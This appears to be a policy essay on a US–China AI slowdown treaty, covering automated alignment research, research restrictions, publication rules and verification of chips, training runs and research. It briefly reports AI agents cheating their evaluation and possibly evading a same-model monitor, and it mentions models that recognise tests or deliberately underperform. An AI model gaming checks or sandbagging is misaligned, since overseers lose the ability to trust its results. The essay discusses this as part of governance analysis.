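Safety and capability research probably overlap most in what Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) calls scalable oversight, the problem of aligning models that are smarter than people. One approach is to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. People will need something like this to supervise models smarter than themselves, but a method that worked well would also let developers train those models sooner.

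### AI systems as alignment researchers

A more capable model may also be a better alignment researcher. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten alignment failures, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, trying to correct it in a small open-weight model with two to seven billion parameters.

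Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked that the code matched the paper and did not use test data or copy a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. Agents could read one another's code and results but never saw the test questions.

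The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a training method raises a model's rate of honest answers from 60 to 90 per cent, it has closed three-quarters of the gap to 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five tests of each failure, so a method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero for that failure.

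For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had not been trying to pass. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further checks still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, each given up to eight hours, proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap, compared with 20 per cent for the human researchers. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher received $150 an hour.

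The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by agents in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs, but their monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed other cases.

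A larger limitation is that all ten failures already had public tests, and nobody has a comparable test for a system that hides its aims until it can act on them. Chen and colleagues first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but later gave it a title with a weaker claim.

A treaty that halted AI development at today's level would still allow this kind of work, because Opus 4.8 already exists. But a developer could have the same agents try to improve scores on tests of general ability, and they would then be searching for more capable models.

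### Measuring the trade-off

Regulators could compare research proposals by their trade-off, the safety gained per unit of capability added:

trade-off = safety gained / capability added.

Neither safety nor capability has an agreed measure. A single capability scale, such as the one that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks, treats a gain in mathematics much like a gain in hacking. Researchers also tend to check whether a safety method lowers capability, while a regulator would need to check whether it raises capability. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions, because they wanted fixes that companies would use. A method that raised those scores would have passed their check.

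Safety is even harder to measure. Closing 85 per cent of the gap on deception tests does not reduce takeover risk by 85 per cent. It might even increase the risk if the model has learned to recognise when it is being tested, because its developers would trust it more.

The ratio of safety gained to capability gained can mislead even when both are measured well. Suppose one method closes 10 per cent of a safety gap and makes training 1 per cent more efficient, while another closes 60 per cent and makes training 20 per cent more efficient. The ratios are 10 and 3, so a regulator who relied on them would choose the first method. But if a safety case requires closing at least half the gap, only the second method is enough. Ratios are therefore best for choosing between methods that would solve the same problem.

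### MIRI's restrictions and alignment work

MIRI's draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capability towards superintelligence or greatly reduce the compute needed
- ways of training models outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

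A division of the agreement's technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and prevent banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Each country would set penalties severe enough to deter banned research, and would give researchers a secure way to report forbidden discoveries they made by accident. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

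The best argument for these restrictions is that compute limits are not enough on their own. Better methods steadily reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, and Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches other than today's deep learning might need so little that counting chips would no longer help. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, an annual efficiency gain of 3 times would fall to 1.12 times or less. The slowdown would probably be smaller, since researchers who defied the ban might concentrate on the most promising ideas.

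Critics object that a ban on AI research would also hold back alignment research. Besides time, alignment researchers need money, computing power and models capable enough to show the failures that matter, and strong models could do some of the work for them. Much of their research would be legal under the draft, which covers only work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. Compute limits would not stop it either. One of the half-hour training runs by Chen and colleagues used less than a thousandth of the amount at which monitoring begins. But the draft might well have covered the original work on human feedback, as a better training method, and researchers who risk prison for misjudging an unclear boundary will avoid work near it.

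Scher and colleagues reply that an AI system able to solve the hardest alignment problems would itself be dangerous to build. That is a good reason not to develop stronger models for alignment research, but it doesn't justify discouraging work with existing ones. Adding alignment to the draft's list of research to encourage, which includes medicine and materials science, would be an easy improvement. The technical body could also consider requests from safety teams that need more compute than the rules allow.

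### Publishing nearly everything

Plan A would allow much more research and make almost all of it public. Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that anyone could see whatever an AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run. The main exceptions would be model weights, which not even researchers could view directly, and customers' data.

The strongest argument for openness is that governments would otherwise have to judge difficult technical questions with advice mainly from the companies they regulate. If the evidence were public, academics and rival companies could find flaws in a safety case before regulators accepted it. Far more people could use the latest models for alignment research, and a company would find it hard to train a hidden loyalty into a system without leaving a record that outsiders could read.

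Publication would work only if regulators acted on what it revealed. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a dataset that makes its model more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that the dataset has also made the model more intelligent. An American agency with 200 staff, which is also handling complaints about bias and environmental harm, contacts the Indian regulator. Before the agency makes any progress, European and American companies copy the technique. Months later, tests suggest that it makes models more inclined to scheme, and the president has to ask other leaders to withdraw a technique that everyone already uses. The commenter doubts that such a system could slow progress by more than a factor of two.

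Cotra concedes that publication would essentially wipe out the leading companies' very valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. She expects governments will probably have to settle for a more limited arrangement based on outside auditors. Publication might also discourage some safety research, because a company that looked for misbehaviour in its own models could not keep embarrassing results private.

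### Secrecy and licensed facilities

Another commenter in the same discussion wants almost the opposite of Plan A, with criminal penalties for sharing new methods with other researchers. Only people with a security clearance could work on advanced AI, and each country would have officials and researchers permanently present in the other's laboratories. The argument for the penalties is that if most progress comes from ideas that people give away, punishing sharing would slow every project at once, including hidden ones. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, built their businesses on the transformer, which Google published in 2017.

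However, the two governments would still learn everything. If a laboratory discovered a way to run a superintelligence on very little hardware, each government could use the method secretly and would suspect the other of doing so. A member of the AI Futures Project adds that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety cases. American law might not allow such restrictions. A 1946 law makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even in private industry, but Scher and colleagues note that the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the law violates free speech, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a publication that planned to reveal how the hydrogen bomb works.

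Governments could restrict risky research to licensed facilities instead of forbidding it. Researchers would study powerful models and new training methods behind a secure boundary, with auditors from both countries present, and would release reports only after a review. Withholding a method is reversible because governments can publish it later, whereas they cannot withdraw a method that has already spread.

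However, ideas are hard to keep secret even in a secure facility. A researcher can memorise an algorithm and take it home, unless the facility also stops staff from leaving or communicating, which few good researchers would accept. A small group of insiders would also be more likely than the whole research community to miss a flaw in a safety case. Plan A considers such facilities but favours publication, because its team fears bad regulation more than hidden projects. Someone who fears hidden projects more should prefer the facilities.

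### How a ceiling changes the calculation

Under a capability ceiling, licensed developers cannot use a more efficient training method to build a more capable model, as they otherwise would. The method makes permitted models cheaper, which helps safety researchers run more experiments. Its main harm is that a hidden project can do more with the chips it has. This applies only if the ceiling limits capability directly, because under a fixed compute cap developers can use better methods to train more capable models.

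The size of the harm depends on how many chips inspectors miss. Plan A's estimate, reported in *Introducing Plan A*, is that they could trace 98.5 per cent. If one project gathered the other 1.5 per cent, it would need methods about 67 times as efficient (1/0.015) to match what all the world's chips could do when the agreement began. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, that takes

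ln 67 / ln *g* years.

The table uses three values of *g* within the wide range of published estimates. Its last column is for a project that has only a tenth of the missing chips and so would need a 667-fold gain.

| Annual gain *g* | Years with all the missing chips | Years with a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10.4 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 2.3 | 3.6 |

Several simplifications make the hidden project look more dangerous than it would be. The calculation assumes that one project holds all the missing chips, but they would probably belong to many owners in different countries. It assumes that every improvement reaches the project at once and works as well on a few chips as on many, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains depended on scale. It also assumes that chips never fail. One of Plan A's critics thinks that most would break after about five years of use.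 If so, a project that improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year would run out of working chips before it caught up.

Another simplification, comparing the hidden project with all the world's chips, works in the opposite direction. Those chips served millions of customers and many companies, so a project would not need to match all of them to train one dangerous model. If the largest training run before the agreement had used 5 per cent of the total, the hidden project could match it with a gain of only 3.3 times, which would take about 13 months at 3 times a year. Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to achieve a harder goal, a decisive advantage over legal projects that keep advancing.

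### Testing publication against the result

Publishing research would bring these dates closer. Plan A's very rough guess is that 67 per cent of algorithmic progress would leak under its preferred rule, 47 per cent from a facility that releases partly redacted reports, and 14 per cent from one whose researchers cannot leave or communicate. If legal research multiplies efficiency by 3 each year and a hidden project receives only what leaks, the project's efficiency is multiplied each year by 3 raised to the power of the leaked share.

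| Rule | Share leaked (per cent) | Hidden project's annual gain | Years to a 67-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 67 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Facility with redacted reports | 47 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| Facility that researchers cannot leave | 14 | 1.2 | 27 |

On these figures, a hidden project would finish nearly two and a half years sooner if research were published than if only redacted reports were released. All three times would be shorter if the project also made its own discoveries.

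Publication could make up for this if it reduced companies' incentive to look for better methods. If legal progress slowed from a factor of 3 a year to about 2.2, the hidden project would take eight years, as it would with redacted reports. But Plan A's team doesn't rely on that. According to a commenter involved in a podcast with one of its members, the member agreed that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come from regulation. The plan would therefore steer companies away from general improvements that anyone can copy and towards ones that spread less easily, such as large collections of training tasks and methods that work only on particular hardware.

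Publishing all research immediately makes sense only if regulators are already limiting general efficiency gains. Until they have shown they can, it would be safer to publish what models do, how testers examined them and most alignment results, but to review new training methods in a licensed facility first. Outsiders would then be unable to fully check some safety cases. Giving researchers from rival companies access to the facility would restore some of that outside scrutiny, because they understand the methods and have a reason to report a competitor's mistakes.

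### A procedure for deciding

The hidden-project calculation also gives regulators a unit for capability added: the months by which a method would bring forward a hidden project's success. If a method divides the compute needed for a given result by *e*, and the hidden project obtains it, the loss is

12 × ln *e* / ln *g* months.

With *g* at 3, a method that divides the compute needed by 1.1 loses one month, and one that halves it loses 7.6 months. Efficiency gains multiply, so the months lost add up, and regulators can keep a running total. They could then use the illustrative thresholds below to decide on each proposal.

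1. Allow the work if it concerns a narrow application and its methods would not improve general-purpose models.
2. Otherwise, ask the researchers which failure they hope to fix or which safety case they hope to strengthen. Prepare a test of this that they will not see.
3. Run a pilot on small models of at least two sizes. Measure the safety gain on the hidden test and the efficiency gain in months, with a margin in case the method works better at larger sizes.
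4. Find out whether an older model or an existing training method could provide most of the same safety.
5. Let the researchers publish if the cost is under one month, and require a licensed facility if it is between one and six. Above six, refuse unless both governments agree that an important safety case depends on the work.
6. Measure the finished method again before releasing anything, and count its cost against a yearly limit, so that a dozen small gains do not add up to a large one.

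Suppose a university team wants to use automated researchers, as Chen and colleagues did, to make an existing small model less deceptive. In the pilot, its method closes 50 per cent of the gap on known tests and 35 per cent on the hidden one. Compute needs fall by 1 per cent, a loss of about three days, though the fall may be measurement error. The regulators let the team publish but require its monitor to reject any run in which the agents try to raise scores for general ability, because the agents could otherwise search for more efficient ways to train models.

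A company then proposes a method that learns from a tenth as much human feedback. The company argues that this would improve safety because experts could check every example carefully, whereas companies now need huge numbers of hurried judgements. In the pilot, the method closes 30 per cent of the gap on known tests but only 5 per cent on the hidden one, and it halves the compute needed. When the regulators combine the carefully checked examples with an existing training method, they get nearly all the safety gain and no gain in efficiency. They refuse the new method and offer to fund the alternative.

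The decision would be harder if the new method had closed 60 per cent of the gap on the hidden test and the alternative had failed. Because the method would shorten the time before a hidden project succeeds by 7.6 months, the proposal would go to both governments. The work could continue in a licensed facility if they agreed that a safety case depended on it. The company might also dispute the value of *g*. If *g* were 6 times a year, halving the compute would shorten the time by only 4.6 months, so the same method would qualify for a facility without going to the governments. Faster background progress makes the effect of each discovery look smaller, but it also leaves less time before a hidden project succeeds. The regulators should therefore set the thresholds as a share of the time remaining rather than as a fixed number of months.

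## Which of these rules each side could check

Regulators can review a research proposal only if someone submits it. Neither government would trust that the other's companies had submitted all of theirs, or that the training runs they carried out were the ones regulators had approved. Rules about chips would be much easier to check than rules about research, because an inspector with access to a building can count the chips inside, but a government may not find out what three researchers are trying on a small cluster unless one of them reports it.

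The table orders five kinds of rule from the easiest to check to the hardest.

| Rule on | What inspectors need to see | Secrets at risk | What exists now | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chip locations | Data centres, chip factories, sales records | Military and intelligence sites, total capacity | Site visits, cameras, customer records | Chips that can securely report where they are |
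| 2. Size of training runs | How each data centre's chips spend their time | Customers, business plans | Company logs, power meters | Tamper-proof recording devices, a secure place to check the records |
| 3. Test results | The model, both under test and in use | Weights, test questions | Outside testers, sealed computing on some chips | Sealed computing that resists a hostile state |
| 4. Training method and architecture | Training code and data | A developer's most valuable methods | Human reviewers, AI tools that look for bugs | An automated reviewer that both sides trust, proof that the reviewed code is what ran |
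| 5. Research by individuals | What people are working on, and with whom | Private messages, unpublished ideas | Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence agencies | A reliable way to find small clusters |

### What the main studies assume

*Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), an Oxford-led study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is deliberately pessimistic. It assumes that developers can train a large model across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve fast, that armies and spy agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even that work. It concludes that, on these assumptions, governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Within political limits, governments can already verify the sharing of knowledge about AI risks, which is close to what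 Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss. For AI-enabled weapons, the prospects for verification improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same five years.

The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate ways to check compliance, based on existing research and 18 expert interviews. It had not yet been peer reviewed. One method uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices attached from outside, one to record the data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. Each method is meant to be sufficient on its own once fully developed, so a violator would have to defeat all six. The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but the technical ones could probably be defeated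 until engineers make substantial progress.

The working paper covers only the use of thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's cap on training, so the paper's cautiously optimistic conclusion does not apply to a limit as low as MIRI's.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also finds that most of the technology needs years of development, but it argues that physical access can often take its place. For example, a government could let inspectors into its data centres instead of waiting for a new kind of chip. The study assumes strong political will on both sides, which neither government has yet shown.

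### Where the chips are

Chips rank first because they are physical objects that few companies make. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms rank lower because they can be copied at almost no cost.

Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that the chips stay there. A later system could locate each chip by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This would reveal only a rough location, which might suit a defence ministry that does not want foreign inspectors in its buildings. But each chip would have to prove its identity with a secret key, and engineers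 would first need to protect those keys better than they do now.

Harack and colleagues list keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites as a best practice. If an army put its AI chips in a separate building, inspectors could count them without seeing anything else.

The agreement could leave out ordinary phones and home computers. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run reached about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and even that used specialised AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could organise in secret.

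### How far to trust the 98.5 per cent

Plan A estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most chips are in enormous data centres, which are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a power station produces. Investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, similarly say that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare.

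The remaining 1.5 per cent is near the pessimistic end of Plan A's range for a Chinese effort to divert chips during the year before a deal. Plan A estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that such an effort would divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power, assuming the United States carries out the plan competently.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips with the power of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Epoch AI's April correction to its ownership data equated roughly 1 million H100-equivalents with 5 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Smuggled chips would then be between 1.5 and 8 per cent of the world's stock, with a median of 3.3 per cent. Many of them may be in data centres that Beijing could declare, so they could still be accounted for,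 but smuggling breaks the trail of customer records that Plan A would use.

A small share of the world's chips could also be a much larger share of China's. Epoch AI's figures from customs records put 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If the missing 1.5 per cent of the world's chips were all in China, they would make up roughly 15 per cent of China's chips. *Introducing Plan A* says that the United States could be confident of locating at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips, but that does not follow from a figure for the whole world. Estimates of how many chips China has also vary so much that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends that the US government monitor cloud companies to find out.

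So 98.5 per cent of chips is a reasonable target for a well-run search, but a treaty should still work if inspectors find only 95 per cent. On the simple calculation used for hidden projects, a project with 5 per cent of the chips would need methods 20 times as efficient to match what all the world's chips could do at the start, while one with 1.5 per cent would need methods 67 times as efficient. If efficiency triples every year, the larger project would take 2.7 years, about a year less than the 3.8 years the smaller one would need.

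Tracking chip production early would help more than searching better for untracked chips later. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock of computing power grew at that rate and inspectors followed every new chip from the factory, the untracked share would fall from 3.3 per cent to about 0.5 per cent in two years. There would be just as many untracked chips, but they would matter less relative to the legal ones.

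### How large the training runs are

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can investigate how the chips have been used. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors confirm that the register is accurate, and the owner shows that the chip-hours not used by those jobs are too few for a forbidden run.

A lower cap on computation leaves a wider safety margin but requires much more precise checks. Nearly 400 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations, MIRI's cap, in a month. In a data centre with 100,000 such chips, that is 0.4 per cent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6 per cent of the chips' time. A run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 39,000 chips for the month, which is far easier to notice.

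Power meters and monthly totals are therefore not enough for a strict limit. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors probably could not reliably tell what kind of job chips are doing from readings such as power use. A newer design, described in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, is meant to record enough evidence to identify every forward pass (each time data goes through a model).

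The design works in four steps:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic between machines. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, points out that technicians can add them to any AI data centre, at several levels of its network.
2. The owner stores the records and gives the inspectors a hash of each one. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. It reveals nothing useful about the contents, but changes if anyone alters the file.
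3. Inspectors pick some of the records at random.
4. A computer with no outside connection checks those records against the hashes and the declared job, and reports only the result.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the inspectors never receive the records themselves, because these contain business secrets and customers' data. Neither side would have to trust chips the other had made.

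Random checks keep the work manageable. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 0.4 per cent of the records are false, 750 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This assumes that the taps miss nothing and that every false record fails the check. Baker and colleagues list both the taps and the analysis of the data they capture among the problems engineers still have to solve.

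A cheaper method would limit how much data can enter or leave a group of chips. A million tokens of text take up about 2 megabytes, while one full update to a model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes. With a narrow enough connection, a group of 128 chips could answer customers' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code, so this method exposes very little. It suits only data centres that are not allowed to train large models.

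Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware for Plan A in the single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the technology will be ready in one to two years, while Harack and colleagues allow for five years of effort. Nobody has yet shown that the technology can withstand a determined government.

### Whether test results are genuine

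Even a well-designed capability test is worthless if the developer tests one model and uses another. Inspectors need to confirm that the model tested and the model used have the same weights and code, but the developer wants to keep the weights secret and the testers want to keep their questions secret.

Part of the technology for checking these rules is already on sale. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes chips that can prove they are genuine and have current security updates. They can also run a program in a sealed area and prove to an outsider which program is running. Both governments could approve a testing program, load the model and the questions into the sealed area, and receive only the score. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced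 state.

Test results rank below the size of training runs because even a genuine score may mislead if the model deliberately underperformed, and because inspectors can test only the models they know about. Tests could still help inspectors check other rules. Scher suggests looking for gains that permitted computing power and known methods cannot explain. If a company's new model were much better than its declared training would explain, inspectors would have a reason to investigate, though not proof of a violation.

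### How developers trained the model

To check a rule on training methods or architecture, inspectors have to examine the code and often the data, which are what a developer most wants to hide from competitors.

Scher proposes that an AI system read the code and report only what matters for the treaty, for instance that a program contains a new training algorithm. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs. For a treaty, both governments would have to trust that the reviewer was competent, that nobody could trick it and that it had seen all the code. If one of the two countries had trained it, the other would wonder whether it overlooked that country's violations.

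Rules on training data would be even harder to check. Researchers have proposed ways to prove which data a model was trained on, but these are not ready for use. It is also difficult to define what counts as an improvement in data.

Publishing methods would make this inspection much easier. Under Plan A, most methods would be public, so a company would have few left to protect. Inspectors would mainly have to confirm that the company was running the code it had published. MIRI's draft restricts the spread of methods, so each inspection under it would risk spreading a method that the draft is meant to contain.

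### What individual researchers are doing

Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on research. Eight are for finding secret projects, 12 are for organisations that have declared themselves, five are for declared chips, and three are for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He leaves open which research a treaty should forbid. He thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem. Even eight H100s are enough for many useful experiments, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

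Governments would therefore depend heavily on people to check compliance. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best means of finding secret projects, and there are precedents for much of what he suggests. The American securities regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, with no right of refusal. No member has ever done so, and such a right adds little to a treaty if governments are afraid to use it.

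Permitted and forbidden research look alike. A team studying why a model deceives people uses the same chips and tools, and often much of the same code, as a team trying to make the model more capable. An inspector who watched both for a week might not be able to tell which was breaking the rules.

Scher replies that few people can do the work, estimating that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced AI. If there were 20,000 and each inspector could interview 200 a year, 100 inspectors could interview all of them annually. Resident auditors could cover the companies where many of the researchers work.

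This shows inspectors where to look, but they would still have to judge what they found. That would be easier if researchers had to register their plans in advance. Regulators could classify each project once, and inspectors would then only have to establish whether anyone had done unregistered work, which is simpler than deciding whether an experiment was dangerous. Regulators would still sometimes misclassify a plan, because nobody can fully predict where research will lead.

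The argument from small numbers may also stop holding once AI systems can do the research themselves, because Scher expects that a secret project will then need only computing power. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal objections than monitoring people, so companies could screen what their models work on. But that screening would cover only chips that inspectors already knew about.

These measures would expose the most secrets, because they would reveal those of individuals as well as companies. Scher warns that governments could misuse them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. That risk is lowest for whistleblower schemes and much higher for software that records everything on a scientist's computer.

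### Why drafters may prefer a cruder rule

A ban on research that makes AI more dangerous would target the risk precisely, but it would be the hardest of these rules to check. A limit on chips or training runs is much easier to check, though it targets the risk less precisely. Drafters can sometimes replace a research ban with such a limit and keep some of the ban's effect.

A permit list like the one in MIRI's draft would restrict the use of new methods even if inspectors never discovered the research behind them. A secret team might still find a method on a small cluster, but its sponsors could not use it in a large data centre without inspectors seeing the code. Scher considers this one of the most valuable checks. To keep models from automating AI research, he suggests limiting code to 5 per cent of the training data, alongside a limit on test scores. Inspectors could measure the share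 of code more easily than they could measure research ability, but this limit would also make models worse at ordinary programming.

A halt is also easier to check than a rising ceiling. If the treaty forbade all new training, inspectors would only have to distinguish training from the use of existing models. Plan A would allow some training, so they would have to distinguish permitted runs from forbidden ones. This favours MIRI's proposal, but its draft loses part of the advantage by allowing monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

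Cruder rules forbid many harmless things, which gives both governments more reason to leave the treaty. Developers could also obey them while the danger grew, if someone discovered an algorithm that needs only modest hardware. A commenter on *AI 2040* largely dismisses that possibility, arguing that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this view, but they could not test a method that nobody has invented.

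For that reason, the agreement should keep research rules even if they are hard to check. Each government could write them into its criminal law, which would deter companies and most researchers even if inspectors could not find every offender. The two governments could then limit formal accusations under the agreement to violations involving chips, training runs and code, where one side can show the other its evidence.

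## Who decides, and what happens when the two governments disagree

Evidence can show whether a company has broken a rule, but the two governments would still have to decide what the rules should be, including whether a new method is safe enough and whether to raise the ceiling this year or next. They could disagree even if both feared a takeover, because most rules would burden one country more than the other.

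### What the same rule costs each country

American companies have the best models, but their lead is short. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A critic of Plan A, writing in *AI 2040* in July 2026, guessed that the lead was about eight months. The American advantage in computing power is much larger. By Epoch AI's figures, the United States has added roughly seven times as much capacity as China since 2022.

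A ceiling at the level of the best American model would erase the US lead in models within months and then keep the two countries even. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A has the same problem. Access to algorithms and time to catch up would attract Beijing, but they are also the terms Washington is most likely to refuse. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would regard it as containment.

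The United States would lose much of the benefit of its chips under a cap on training compute. Both countries have far more chips than a training run at MIRI's limit would need. American companies could use the rest to serve customers, but not to train a larger model. Better methods would then matter more, and Sheehan (2026) notes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* how inventive Chinese researchers have been with much less computing power.

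For now, limits on open-weight models would mainly affect China. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, explains that Chinese companies publish their models so that businesses at home and abroad will build on them. Beijing would therefore see pressure to stop publishing them as an attempt to hold back its industry. Such limits would also contradict the Trump administration's 2025 action plan, which encourages open models.

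China may also doubt that it needs a deal. The critic of Plan A lists fields that China leads, including electricity, batteries and industrial robots, and doubts that a country this confident would accept very intrusive inspections to avoid falling behind in AI. One of the plan's authors replied that if China did catch up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more.

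The governments might find it easier to sign a package of rules than any single rule, because different rules hurt different countries. The United States could accept a ceiling that ends its lead in return for Chinese limits on open weights. But several people who have advised on the talks oppose this kind of bargaining.

### What the advisers and the governments want

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, comes closest to supporting an agreement with limits. MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as wanting some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". He also wants tighter chip export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and says these would not rule out cooperation on safety. But the controls would make Beijing harder to persuade, because it would be accepting limits while losing access to chips.

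Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, does not expect arms control. He suggests a way to manage crises, with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too ambitious for now. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share ways of testing models and reducing risks, without either side making its actions conditional on the other's. Red lines might follow once the two sides had rebuilt some trust.

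Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, calls his similar approach "AI safety in parallel". Each government would make AI safer for its own reasons, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. But he would turn down a deal if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in exchange for chips, because he doubts that a government would do such difficult work well if it saw the work as a grudging concession. He accepts that his approach may not be enough.

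The R Street Institute favours talks without a binding agreement. Besides Japan's exit from the naval treaty, it cites the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed before secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history, while other members kept to the rules. However, the convention had no inspectors, so the example is stronger evidence against agreements without verification than against agreements in general.

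Neither government has endorsed a slowdown. Trump opposes global regulation of AI, and Beijing prefers to work through the UN and a World AI Cooperation Organization it proposes to base in Shanghai.

Parallel safety work is a sensible start, and it would survive a bad year in US–China relations better than a treaty would. But it cannot produce limits on AI, because a government that gives up a lead will want to know that its rival is bound too. An agreement with limits needs a procedure for settling disputes, which parallel work does not, since neither government owes the other anything.

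### The missing procedure in Plan A

Plan A says little about how governments would decide what to prohibit. In its scenario, a training practice ends up banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", generally agree that it is unsafe. The scenario's 2031 dispute over continual learning ends only after the two presidents threaten each other.

The critic in *AI 2040* mainly objects that this is only half a deal. A treaty should narrow what the parties have to bargain over, so that the stronger side does not get its way each time. If bargaining fails under Plan A, the two governments are left threatening to destroy each other's newest data centres. Nuclear deterrence has worked partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but in an AI dispute the warning would come from a panel of experts who often disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI chips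 might also make this threat for reasons unrelated to AI.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had chosen well. The author offered to adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one, and argued that public research and the threat to data centres would improve on the present situation even if governments handled each dispute as it arose. The critic answered that officials would hesitate to give a rival the power to destroy their economy without knowing how the two governments would settle disputes by lesser means.

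The author is probably right that an improvised arrangement would be better than none, but doesn't answer the critic's question about whether anyone would sign. The critic also suspects that any procedure acceptable to one country would be unacceptable to the other. That is too pessimistic, since rival governments have agreed on such procedures before.

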